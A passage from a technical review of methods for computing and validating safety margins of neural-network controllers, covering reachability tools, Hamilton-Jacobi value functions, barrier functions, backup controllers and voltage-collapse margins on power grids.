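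CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour for the quadrotor because it divided the starting range into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each direction. Both tools that tried the docking problem failed. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states it calculated grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a nonlinear condition that ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target.

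Frequent control updates also make proofs harder. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA completed a proof after its team reduced the starting range to 40% of its original width in each direction. The teams using the other tools reported no proof.

In the pendulum benchmark, the result depended on the assumed timing of the controller. The benchmark controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it between updates. Three tools modelled this behaviour and proved that the pendulum met the requirement. immrax can handle only a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum reached its target range too late. Both results are correct for the control loops that the tools analysed, so a margin calculation has to use the update rate of the installed controller.

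Finding a violation is usually quicker than proving that none exists. For a simplified aircraft whose policy breaks its requirement, three tools found a violating run within seven seconds. One of the double-pendulum policies that failed is labeled "more robust", but it faced a tighter requirement than the "less robust" one.

The teams obtained these timings with settings chosen for each benchmark, such as the polynomial's accuracy or the number of pieces. An operator who needs a new margin after every change of weights may have no time to tune them. Progress from 2025 was mostly in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of solved problems hardly changed.

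Tools that check a network by itself can attempt much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters, and its power-grid networks have up to 680,000. These tools bound the output only once, so their errors don't feed into a next step.

### Fast bounds and long horizons

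Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, makes the loop fast enough to run while a robot moves. Earlier tools often convert the plant's Taylor model into a plain box before bounding the network, which discards the connections between states. DiffReach instead uses linear expressions throughout. It gives CROWN's upper and lower lines the same slope, so the network's output is also a linear expression plus an interval, which the plant calculation can use directly. All the arrays have a fixed size, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

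In the largest test, six quadrotors flew in different directions while spring-like forces pulled them towards the centre of the group. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds to bound this 72-state system over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. The calculated position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The paper presents this as a test of how the method scales with the number of states and doesn't describe a neural-network policy in the control loop, so the computing time is not directly comparable with the ARCH-COMP results.

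Bounds for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 states were looser. The calculated range for one coordinate of the arm's tip was 1.75 times as wide as the simulated range, and dividing the starting range into 512 pieces only reduced this ratio to 1.53. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how tight the bounds will be.

A separate test included a neural-network controller for one quadrotor. The calculated volume was typically 1.9 times the simulated volume over the basic horizon, and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the starting range into eight pieces lowered the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

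A margin depends on the width of the bounds, so comparing volumes makes the finite results look worse for this purpose than they are. If the volume covers all 12 states, a ratio of 18.6 means the ranges are about 28% wider on average. The infinite bounds are the more serious problem because they give no margin at all.

One way to reduce the growth is to treat several control steps as a single formula and bound that, instead of drawing a new box after every step. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) use this approach in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* and explain that it gives tighter sets but takes more computation. For an unlimited horizon, engineers can look for an invariant set, or for a value or barrier function, which rates individual states instead of following a set through time.

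### Training a policy that is easier to bound

Two policies can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how tightly software can bound where they take the system. The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP was designed to show this. Its robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and both policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Engineers trained the first on single states, as is usual, and the second on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove that the first policy meets the requirement and 2.3 seconds for the second.

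Chaudhury and colleagues use the bounds during training. In each round, their software runs CROWN through the closed loop to calculate the reachable sets, then adjusts the weights to move the sets towards the goal, keep them away from obstacles and make them smaller. For a simple vehicle, they compared a strong penalty on the size of the sets with a weak one. The simulated paths were nearly the same, but the CROWN bounds were much tighter with the strong penalty.

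Training also rewarded the policy for making consecutive sets similar. In one run, the calculated set at step 23 lay inside the set at step 22, so the vehicle could never leave the earlier set. This extended the proof from 23 steps to all time.

A penalty during training doesn't guarantee a safe policy, so the owner still has to verify the finished weights. The penalty may also reduce performance, though Shen and Chou found only a slight loss in prediction and tracking accuracy, along with much smaller reachable sets. In planning tests with large disturbances, these models, paired with a planner that used the sets, succeeded more often than ordinary models and planning.

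For a utility, the main drawback is that tighter bounds require the cooperation of whoever trains the policy. A utility that buys a controller could ask for them in the contract, but it can't get them afterwards without changing the weights.

### Networks that predict power-flow solutions

Giraud and colleagues calculated network bounds for power grids much larger than the ARCH-COMP plants. The networks replace AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. They predict the solution from the load at each bus. The bounds cover every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, on grids with 57 to 793 buses.

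A verifier normally returns only yes or no. To get a number, Giraud and colleagues check whether the violation always stays below a threshold, then lower the threshold if it does and raise it if it doesn't, halving the remaining range each time. They stop when the range is small or time runs out. The same search could measure a positive margin by checking whether the voltage always stays at least 0.01 pu inside its limit, then 0.02 pu, and so on.

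They also compared ordinary training with training that penalises the worst violation CROWN allows. The table shows results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. The sampled figures are the largest violations in 5,000 test cases.

| Grid | Ordinary training: sampled | Ordinary training: proven bound | Worst-case training: sampled | Worst-case training: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
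| 57 buses | 0.00 pu | 3.44 pu | 0.00 pu | 0.13 pu |
| 118 buses | 0.03 pu | 1.32 pu | 0.02 pu | 0.38 pu |
| 300 buses | 0.13 pu | 2.73 pu | 0.08 pu | 0.37 pu |
| 793 buses | 0.01 pu | 53.0 pu | 0.05 pu | 0.35 pu |

Samples can miss the worst case and the proven bound can exaggerate it, so the true worst case lies between the largest sampled violation and the bound. For the 793-bus grid, this range was 0.01 to 53 pu with ordinary training, too wide to be useful. With worst-case training it was 0.05 to 0.35 pu. The bound was about 150 times lower, even though the largest sampled violation was higher.

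The method produced a bound for every type of limit, which is what the abstract means by "successfully verify all operational constraints". Most of the bounds still allow violations, and 0.35 pu is seven times the usual 5% voltage band. The bounds did rule out violations of some limits, including line overloads on the 57-bus grid.

These networks also have a simpler task than a controller. They map each set of loads to one recommended operating point, which does not affect the next recommendation. In a closed loop, errors in the bounds accumulate from one command to the next. Giraud and colleagues leave limits that involve time, such as how fast a generator can change its output, to future work.

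In this study, a second type of network predicted only generator settings, and an ordinary power-flow program then calculated the remaining voltages. That program is iterative, so CROWN has no fixed formula to work through. Giraud and colleagues could therefore bound the generator settings but not the voltages at the other buses. Closed loops on a grid raise the same difficulty, because a feeder model has the same kind of equations in its plant step. Computing a reachable set for a voltage controller requires enclosing the solutions of those equations as well as the network's output.

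### Without the weights or a trusted model

CROWN and similar methods need the policy's weights. If the vendor keeps them secret, an engineer can still use the physical limits of the equipment to bound the state. In the scalar example, suppose the device can deliver a command of at most 0.1 in either direction. The next radius is then at most 1.2r + 0.1. Starting from 0.1, this bound grows to 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.99, and passes the limit at the sixth step. This guarantees that x stays inside its limit for five steps under any policy, before or after retraining. The figure is pessimistic because it allows for policies that always push x towards the limit.

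Querying the policy can narrow the range of possible commands if the engineer also knows how fast the command can change with the state. Without that limit, the command could be anything between two queried states. Suppose the command never changes by more than the state does. If the engineer queries the policy at states 0.01 apart, the command at any state in between is within 0.005 of the command at a queried state. Covering a range of 0.2 in one state variable takes 21 queries. With 12 variables, a grid with the same spacing would take 21^12 queries, so the approach works only for very small systems.

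Simulated runs scale better but give weaker evidence. If 299 independent runs stay within the limit, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would cross it. A margin based on the largest excursion in those runs is optimistic, because other runs could go further. Nath and colleagues add that methods that estimate reachable sets from simulations need many more samples as the horizon grows.

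A large planning network can be used without verifying it if it only proposes a path and a separate network with at most about 100 neurons steers the vehicle along it. The planners have millions of parameters, but guaranteed bounds on the closed loop can be computed only for controllers with at most a few hundred neurons. The verifier treats the path as fixed and bounds the loop formed by the small network and the vehicle. In tests with a quadcopter and ground robots, when the planner proposed an unsafe path, the method used a stored path that had already passed this check.

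The same arrangement could work for a grid controller whose weights are secret, because the verifier needs the proposed schedule but not the weights. A utility would need its own small controller to follow the schedule, and the verifier would have to check each new schedule.

A wrong plant model is harder to work around. In the scalar example, suppose the true coefficient is 2.1 instead of 1.2. With u = x, the state then grows by 10% at each step and can cross the limit at step 25. The calculation with 1.2 still gives a margin of 0.9 for all time, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

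If the engineer can bound the model's error, the calculation can include it as a disturbance. If each prediction could be wrong by up to 0.05, the linear bounds give a next radius of 0.7r + 0.05, which levels off at 0.17 and leaves a margin of 0.83. An error of more than 0.3 at each step would eventually remove the margin. The true loop could tolerate an error of up to 0.8, so loose bounds also make the system look less tolerant of model error than it is.

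Shen and Chou's guarantees apply only to their learned plant models, and they suggest estimating the error limit with conformal prediction. The resulting margin holds at a stated coverage rate, not in every run, and the error limit needs recalibrating after retraining.

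## Reading the margin from a value function

Software has to calculate a new reachable set for every new starting range. With a value function, it does most of the calculation before operation begins, assigning a margin to every state. During operation, it only has to look up the margin for the current state.

### The closest approach to failure

Let h(s) be the distance from a state s to the operating limit, positive on the safe side and negative beyond it. The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value V(s) is the smallest h that will occur from s onwards if the best possible controller takes over now. (In this section V stands for value, not voltage.) For a system that moves in steps, it satisfies

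V(s) = min( h(s), max over actions of V(next state) )

The closest approach is the smaller of the present distance and the closest approach from the next state onwards. Taking the maximum selects the action that leads to the best next state.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², but its learned policy brakes at 3 m/s². Here h is the distance to the wall.

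| Time | Distance and speed, braking at 5 m/s² | Distance and speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m, 20 m/s | 50 m, 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 32.5 m, 15 m/s | 31.5 m, 17 m/s |
| 2 s | 20 m, 10 m/s | 16 m, 14 m/s |
| 3 s | 12.5 m, 5 m/s | 3.5 m, 11 m/s |
| 4 s | 10 m, stopped | −6 m, 8 m/s |
| 6.7 s | 10 m, stopped | −16.7 m, stopped |

The recursion works backwards from the moment the car stops, 10 m from the wall, where the value is 10 m. One second earlier, the car was 12.5 m from the wall, and the value was the smaller of 12.5 m and 10 m, which is 10 m. The value stays at 10 m for every earlier step, back to the start. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), or 40 m, so the best-response margin is 50 − 40 = 10 m.

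For the policy margin, the installed policy π replaces the maximum:

V_π(s) = min( h(s), V_π(next state under π) )

Braking at 3 m/s² takes 66.7 m, so the policy margin is −16.7 m. The car would hit the wall at 10 m/s. The size of the negative margin is how far past the wall the car would stop if the wall were not there.

Tools use different sign conventions. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) defines both values so that a positive number means a violation, so every minimum above becomes a maximum and vice versa.

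### What survives retraining

The best-response margin depends on what the brakes can do, regardless of how the policy uses them. If the owner retrains the policy to brake at 4.4 m/s², an engineer has to recalculate the policy margin, which rises from −16.7 to 4.5 m. The best-response margin stays at 10 m.

A change in the plant invalidates the best-response margin. For example, on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the margin drops to exactly zero. If the engineer can bound such changes in advance, the recursion can assume the worst disturbance as well as the best action at every step. For a slope that might reduce braking by up to 0.5 m/s², this gives a margin of 5.6 m.

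The policy also determines how quickly the best-response margin runs out. Under the gentle policy, the margin falls from 10 to 2.6 m in the first second and reaches zero after 1.4 seconds. Until then, another controller could take over and stop the car in time. A positive best-response margin therefore means that some controller could prevent a failure, but the installed policy might not. If the margin is negative, retraining the policy cannot help.

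A margin of 10 m is the distance left at the worst moment, in the units of h. It does not measure how much other quantities, such as speed, could safely change. At 50 m from the wall, the car could travel at up to 22.4 m/s and still stop, so the same state has a margin of 2.4 m/s in speed.

When the value function is defined over an infinite horizon, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which some controller can keep the system forever without crossing the limit. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves this by contradiction. If a larger set existed, it would contain a state with a negative value. From that state, the system eventually crosses the limit under every control signal, so no controller could keep it inside the set.

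### The cost of a grid of states

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

min( ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(s, u), h(s) − V ) = 0

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under the control action u, and ∇V is how the value changes with each state variable. At the end of the horizon, V equals h. Before that, either the best action keeps the value constant along the path, or the closest approach is happening now and V equals h.

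Software usually solves the equation backwards in time on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six, which would take about four terabytes at four bytes per point. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts the limit of grid solvers at six state variables. Once the grid has been computed, software can find the present margin by interpolating between neighbouring points.

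Computing the policy margin at a single state can take much less computation. If the model has no disturbances, the engineer simulates the closed loop once from that state and records the smallest value of h. This works with many state variables and needs only query access to the policy, so it is easy to repeat after retraining. But each simulation covers only one starting state, and if the model includes disturbances, the engineer must search for the worst one.

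### Policy margins for a neural network

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute the policy margin for neural-network controllers with inaccurate sensors. At each grid point, they use a version of the CROWN method to bound the commands the network could give for any measurement within the sensor's error. They then solve the equation with the worst command in that range instead of the best one. Apart from the grid's numerical error, the result can understate the margin but not overstate it.

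They applied this to a simulated lunar rover that must avoid obstacles in the dark. Its position estimate can drift by 0.1 m in each direction for every second that its headlights are off. Computing the network's bounds took about 30 minutes, and solving for the value took about 20 seconds. From the result they calculated a margin in seconds, which is how long the rover could drive in the dark from each state before it had to switch on its headlights. The neural network had to switch the headlights on slightly earlier than the planner it had learned to imitate.

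A simpler rover test compared the grid method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. The grid method doesn't accumulate error from re-enclosing a set at every step. It is practical here because the rover has only three state variables.

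Lin and colleagues simulated the original planner 10,000 times from every grid state, with random sensor errors, and still missed many of the unsafe states that the value function revealed.

They also used the value to choose a controller. A controller that taxis an aircraft by camera kept it on the runway for error bounds covering 99.68% of the errors seen in testing. With bounds covering 99.7%, the controller was no longer safe, but they could tell from the value at the starting state which other settings of its two gains were safe.

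### How learned values go wrong

A neural network can approximate V for systems with too many variables for a grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. Wang and colleagues used it for a robot arm with 14 state variables. Their planner plans only a short time ahead, so they require each plan to end in a state from which the arm can remain safe, according to the learned value. They require this value to be slightly above zero to allow for errors in the network, but there is no proof that this buffer is large enough.

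Another approach trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the value of a state or action from experience. Training usually requires a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that the estimates converge:

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min( h(s), max over actions of V_γ(next state) )

This formula mixes the present distance into the margin, which can only raise it. With γ = 0.95 and one-second steps, the car's best-response margin is 13.6 m instead of 10 m. For a policy that brakes at 3.8 m/s², the discounted value is +3.1 m, although the car would overrun the wall by 2.6 m. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

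Jang and Xiao identify another source of optimism. A function can satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at almost every state and still be wrong because of the few states where it has a kink. They prove that, without disturbances, such a function can overestimate the true value but never underestimate it. A trained network also has ordinary approximation errors in both directions. The dangerous ones produce false-safe states, where the network's output indicates safety but no controller could prevent a failure.

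One study tested six earlier methods on a simulated car that steers around obstacles at constant speed. Each run started from a state the method had rated safe and followed the method's own safety policy. Across nine obstacle settings, the best method's highest collision rate was 0.6%, and the worst method's was 14.6%.

Results can also vary between training runs. Li and colleagues used an earlier reachability-based method to train a simulated running robot with a speed limit five times, and two of the five resulting policies broke the limit at almost every step. A critic trained alongside the policy also changes whenever the policy learns, so it loses the main advantage of a best-response margin. To keep that advantage, an operator could train the critic separately and freeze it.

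### Restoring a guarantee

One remedy is to make the network's errors conservative. A function W is positive or zero only at safe states if W never exceeds h and, wherever W ≥ 0, some action keeps W from falling. A controller that starts where W ≥ 0 and keeps taking such actions holds W, and therefore h, at or above zero.

For the car, let W = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall. This is the margin if the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². Under the real maximum of 5 m/s², W rises by 0.25v per second, so it meets both conditions. Its margin at the start is 0 instead of 10 m, which is pessimistic but valid. The function d − v²/12 gives a starting margin of 16.7 m, but it fails the second condition because it falls by v/6 per second even under full braking.

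Jang and Xiao build the first condition into their network, which outputs a smoothed version of h minus a positive amount. Training enlarges the set of states that the network classifies as safe and penalizes violations of the second condition. The software also searches for the worst violations and adds them to the training data.

In the nine settings above, the network had no collisions and no false-safe states, and it recognised 96.7 to 99.9% of the truly safe states. It failed only in more crowded scenes, where it had to merge obstacles. The network caps h at a fixed value, which leaves the boundary of the safe set unchanged but makes all margins above the cap look the same.

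On a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, the network's collision rate was between 0.004% and 0.16%. A version of DeepReach trained separately for each scene had rates between 0.10% and 13.2%. But the conservative network had a smaller usable range. Among dense obstacles, it classified only 79% of the known safe states as safe, compared with over 99% for DeepReach.

Scenario tests instead correct a network after training. The engineer samples states whose learned value exceeds some level, simulates each one, and raises the level until failures are rare enough. Only states above the final level count as safe. This correction can also reject many safe states. In the largest scenes for the simulated car, one earlier method recognised 94% of the safe states before correction, but only 66% after Jang and Xiao corrected it to the same statistical assurance as their own network.

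If the engineer knows that the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, accepting only states with a learned value of at least ε rules out false-safe states. Li and colleagues prove this for their critic, but they don't establish an error bound, which they describe as hard to obtain. Their experiments use a threshold of zero.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold during operation with an adaptive form of conformal prediction. At each step, their filter compares the value predicted for an action with the value calculated one step later. It records by how much the prediction was too high and adds a high quantile of these errors to the threshold. If the predicted value of the task policy's next action falls below the threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

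This method guarantees the error rate only as a long-run average. With a target error rate of 10% and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula allows errors in up to 29% of the first 100 steps and 12% of the first 1,000. Because the method compares each prediction with a later value from the same network, a network that is consistently too optimistic passes. The guarantee therefore covers the network's consistency rather than the number of collisions.

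Formal verification would prove the two conditions for every state. For d − v²/8, this takes one line of algebra, because 0.25v is never negative while the car moves forward. For a neural network, software has to bound the output and its rate of change over many small regions of the state space. Jang and Xiao cite 2025 work on formally verified neural value functions, but they treat the second condition in their own method as a training target and leave verifying it to future work.

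### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero on its boundary. In every state of the set, some action must satisfy

db/dt ≥ −γb

where γ is now a positive rate, not a discount factor. The function may fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. This is often cheaper than finding V because the engineer can choose a smaller safe set and only has to check the condition.

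A safety filter uses this condition to correct a learned policy, changing each command as little as possible. With b = d − v²/10 and γ = 1 per second, the car must brake at a rate of at least 5(1 − b/v) m/s². This minimum is 2.5 m/s² at the start, so the filter does not change the policy's command of 3 m/s². After 0.3 seconds the minimum exceeds 3 m/s², and the filter begins to add braking. It intervenes earlier and more gently than a backup that waits 1.4 seconds and then brakes fully.

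The number b is often not a distance. For voltage and frequency, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use

b_v = (v − v_min)(v_max − v) and b_ω = Δω_max² − (ω − ω₀)²

where v is now a bus voltage, ω a generator's speed and ω₀ its nominal value. Both functions have squared units. In a band from 0.95 to 1.05 pu, b_v is 0.0025 at 1.00 pu and 0.0009 at 0.96 pu. It has kept 36% of its highest value, although only 20% of the distance to the limit remains. The engineer can recover the distance as 0.05 − √(0.0025 − b_v), which gives 0.01 pu.

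Even then, the result describes the present voltage, not the closest it will come to its limit. In the 39-bus model, a command passes through several stages of the generator's voltage control before it affects the voltage, so the filter must also use the barrier's higher derivatives.

Many functions share the same boundary but have different values away from it. For the car, d − v²/10 equals 10 m, doubling it gives 20 m, and √(10d) − v equals 2.4 m/s. All three are zero in the same states, so they separate safe states from unsafe ones equally well. Only the first gives how much distance the car has to spare when stopping, and the third gives how much speed it has to spare. An engineer who wants a margin therefore has to choose a function with a physical unit and record any scaling.

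Scaling matters more when a function combines several limits. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a car's distance to obstacles with a measure of its stability in a skid. It divides each by a positive constant, which preserves its sign and its boundary, and then takes a smooth maximum. The constants affect which limit dominates away from the boundary. Because the maximum is smooth, they also slightly shift the combined boundary where the car is close to both limits.

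### Regions of attraction and backup controllers

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its target. Engineers often estimate this region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function L that falls along every path under that controller. If L falls everywhere inside the region L ≤ c, a system that starts there stays there.

Suppose a robot follows a path with L = e² + 4θ² and c = 1, where e is its sideways error in metres and θ is its heading error in radians. At e = 0.5 and θ = 0.25, L is 0.5, so c − L is also 0.5. That number has no useful unit, and multiplying both L and c by 100 would change it to 50. The margin in metres is the extra sideways error that would raise L to c at the same heading. It is 0.37 m under either scaling.

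Such a region is especially useful when it belongs to a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, an uncertified learned controller may run the system only while a certified backup could still recover it, so the monitor needs the backup's policy margin. For the car, a backup that brakes at 4.8 m/s² has a margin of 8.3 m. This is slightly below the best-response margin of 10 m and, like that margin, doesn't change when the owner retrains the learned policy. When the gentle policy is controlling the car, the backup has to take over within 1.2 seconds.

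A single ellipse that is safe in all conditions can be much smaller than the true region of attraction, so the backup takes over too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, build a larger region while a delivery robot runs. The robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and its ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Their method does most of the work in advance:

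1. **Find a core region.** Software finds an ellipse from which the backup provably converges, whatever the path's curvature within the permitted range.
2. **Extend it cell by cell.** For each narrow range of curvatures, the software divides the other states into cells. It keeps a cell if a reachable-set calculation shows that every path from it stays within 1 m and enters the ellipse.
3. **Combine regions at run time.** The monitor takes the curvatures that the robot will meet during a recovery and intersects only the stored regions for those.
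4. **Check the next state.** The learned controller stays in charge if its next predicted state lies in the combined region of at least one backup. Otherwise the last backup that passed the check takes over.

On a long left bend, the region doesn't have to be safe for right bends, so it can be larger. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control updates. Jäger and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot whose main controller was trained by imitation.

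The proof covers only the modelled dynamics, for which looking one step ahead is enough. Experiments in a more realistic simulator and on the robot itself were used to find out how far ahead the check should look in practice. The check gives a yes or no, but an engineer could turn it into a margin by measuring the distance to the edge of the combined region.

### What exists at grid scale

Little research uses full Hamilton-Jacobi values for whole power grids. The standard 39-bus model has ten generators, which gives 20 state variables even if each generator is described only by its angle and speed. Most grid work therefore uses barrier functions, regions of attraction or simplified models.

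Josz, Molzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems via Occupation Measures*, proposed inner and outer approximations of the region from which a grid returns to normal operation after a disturbance. Operators can then check a state by the sign of a polynomial, and they need to simulate only the states between the two approximations. *Maximal Positive Invariant Set Determination for Transient Stability Assessment in Power Systems* (2018) applied a related method to a single generator.

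*Power System CBFs* combines a barrier filter, which can correct a learned policy, with an offline reachable-set check, and applies them to a four-generator system and the 39-bus model. It reports that earlier reachable-set studies had reached about 30 buses, without a safety filter in the loop. The theory applies only between events such as a limiter reaching its stop, so it does not cover the moment when a generator runs out of reactive power and the margin suddenly drops.

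*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) gives each inverter its own filter, which needs only local estimates of the frequency and its rate of change. In simulations of the 39-bus model, the filters could contain frequency swings, but violations occurred when the filters reacted too slowly or the inverters reached their power limits. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on several seconds of the 39-bus model's behaviour in under a second, but it uses a linear model and forward reachable sets.

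*Beyond Binary Controllability* (Albustami, Taha and Kazma, 2026) gives the closest result to a best-response margin for a large grid. The method takes a target state, such as recovery from a disturbance, and calculates how far it lies from the states that the grid's controls could reach within ten seconds. If the controls can raise the frequency by at most 0.10 Hz and the target requires 0.15 Hz, the result is −0.05 Hz. The calculation also shows which generators or buses contribute most to the shortfall.

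This index is zero for every reachable target, so it measures a shortage of control but not how much control is left. It considers only the state at the end of the ten seconds, so it can miss a limit crossed on the way to the target. In a full grid model, it also combines frequencies, angles and voltages into one distance, so it has the same units problem as a mixed robustness score.

The largest test was a linearised 200-bus model with 694 variables and 98 control inputs. The reference calculation averaged 18 seconds in one set of tests and 1.8 seconds in another. A faster method took about 0.3 seconds when it succeeded, but came within 0.01 of the reference result in only 40% of cases. That tolerance is about a sixth of the average shortfall in the second set of tests. CORA, one of the reachable-set tools from the previous section, took 13 seconds on a nine-bus model and failed on the 39-bus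 and 200-bus models.

The shortfall grew as the load and the share of renewables increased. Albustami and colleagues also tightened the control limits as both increased, so part of this trend is due to the tighter limits.

An exact value function could still be practical for a small part of a grid. Suppose a battery holds 4 MWh and must supply 1 MW for the next three hours to keep a line within its rating. The best-response margin is 1 MWh. A learned policy that also sells energy and discharges at 1.5 MW would run out 20 minutes early, so its margin is −0.5 MWh. A table of the value function with 100 points each for the battery's charge and the time remaining has only 10,000 entries. Adding the load and the line's temperature at the same resolution would increase this to 100 million, which is still manageable.

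## Testing the margin estimate and keeping it valid through controller updates

A wrong margin estimate can go unnoticed for years on a grid that never comes near its limit. The direct test is to push the system to its limit, which engineers can do safely only in a simulator, and check whether the estimate reaches zero at the same moment. The simulated plant has to run under the installed policy, with the same weights, delays and device limits as in service, because an idealised controller would create a different closed loop.

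### Pushing the system to its limit

The test has four steps:

1. **Choose the directions.** List several ways in which the stress could grow, including after outages.
2. **Run to the limit.** Increase the stress until the simulated system crosses the limit, and record the estimate at every step.
3. **Find the true margin.** Subtract the stress at each step from the stress at the crossing.
4. **Compare.** Subtract the true margin from the estimate. A positive error means that the estimate was too optimistic.

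Engineers should report the margin estimate's bias, worst optimistic error, lead time, and share of time with no answer. The bias is the average error, and the worst optimistic error is the largest overestimate of the margin. The lead time is the time between the alarm and the system reaching the limit. The share of time with no answer includes every step where the calculation failed or did not finish. Engineers should also report this share separately for steps close to the limit, where a missing answer matters most.

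The simulator should model how the system changes over time. Hashima, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) warn in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* that static margins may overlook instability that arises when slow and fast voltage changes interact. They demonstrate their method on a four-bus system with tap changers and generator excitation limiters.

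The example line shows why one direction is not enough. The estimate is the Thévenin margin from a PMU on the grid side of the device, and it assumes the device's output will keep growing in proportion to the load. The policy holds the voltage at 1.0 pu with up to 0.5 pu of reactive power, and the load starts at 1.2 pu. All figures are in per unit of load.

| Test | True collapse | Bias | Worst optimistic error |
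|---|---|---|---|
| Load grows, no reactive demand | 2.45 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Added load has a power factor of 0.95 | 2.17 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| One of the two parallel lines is out | 1.41 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Load grows, retrained policy with up to 0.3 pu | 2.28 | +0.08 | +0.15 |

The worst error always comes when the device reaches its maximum. With both lines in service, the readings at a load of 1.2 pu are the same in all three tests, so the estimated margin is 1.13 pu each time, but the true margins are 1.25, 0.97 and 1.08 pu. An engineer who tested only the first direction would have found almost no bias and missed the error of 0.30 pu.

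Tracing extra directions need not take long. On a 300-bus system, Shan traced single paths to collapse in 1.1 to 10.2 seconds, depending on the method. Querying a policy in the loop adds to that time.

Engineers should also list the score of every run, not just the average. In the hardest F-16 test described earlier, Beirami and Islam report the same average robustness score, 0.017, for the throttle limit, which passed 15 of 20 runs, and the conformal filter, which passed 19. The figures for the throttle limit can't all be right. With a tolerance of 2%, no run can score above 0.02, so 15 passes and 5 failures can average at most 0.015. The mistake would have been visible in a list of all 20 scores. With so few runs, the difference between 15 and 19 passes could also be due to chance.

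### How much warning an index gives

Suppose the load on the example line starts at 1.2 pu and rises by 0.05 pu a minute under the original policy. The operator watches the Thévenin ratio calculated from voltage and current magnitudes. This ratio stays at zero while the controller holds the voltage constant.

| Minutes from the start | Load (pu) | What happens | True margin to collapse (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|
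| 0 | 1.20 | The load starts to rise | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1.94 | The device reaches its maximum and the ratio begins to move | 0.51 |
| 20 | 2.18 | The voltage falls to 0.95 pu | 0.27 |
| 25 | 2.45 | The voltage collapses | 0 |

The ratio gives about 5 minutes of warning before the voltage limit and 10 before collapse. A correct margin would show the decline from the start, 25 minutes before collapse.

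With the retrained policy, which uses at most 0.3 pu, the ratio starts to move after only 6 minutes, 7 minutes before the system reaches the voltage limit and 15 minutes before it collapses. The system reaches the limit and collapses sooner than under the original policy, but the warning is longer because the retrained policy reaches its 0.3 pu maximum earlier. A longer lead time therefore does not by itself mean a safer system.

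An index can also receive a signal when a device reaches its limit. *Monitoring voltage collapse margin with synchrophasors across transmission corridors with multiple lines* (2014) treats a generator as a negative load once it reaches its reactive power limit. The signal comes from the control centre or from PMU readings at the generator. This corrects the index from minute 15 onwards but gives no earlier warning.

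Errors in the estimate also shorten the lead time. If the operator sets an alarm at a margin of 0.5 pu, a correct estimate gives 10 minutes' notice, but the grid-side Thévenin estimate gives less than 7 minutes in the test with a power factor of 0.95.

### What to redo after an update

The work after an update depends on how the measure uses the policy.

| Measure | After the policy changes |
|---|---|
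| Thévenin, line and sensitivity indices; scores of recorded signals | Keep the formula. Repeat the simulator test for any index used as a margin |
| Best-response value; safe region of a fixed backup controller | Keep it, unless the plant, the limits or the backup changed |
| Conformal bounds | Recalibrate on new runs |
| Loadability with the policy in the power flow; reachable sets; policy value functions | Recompute in full |
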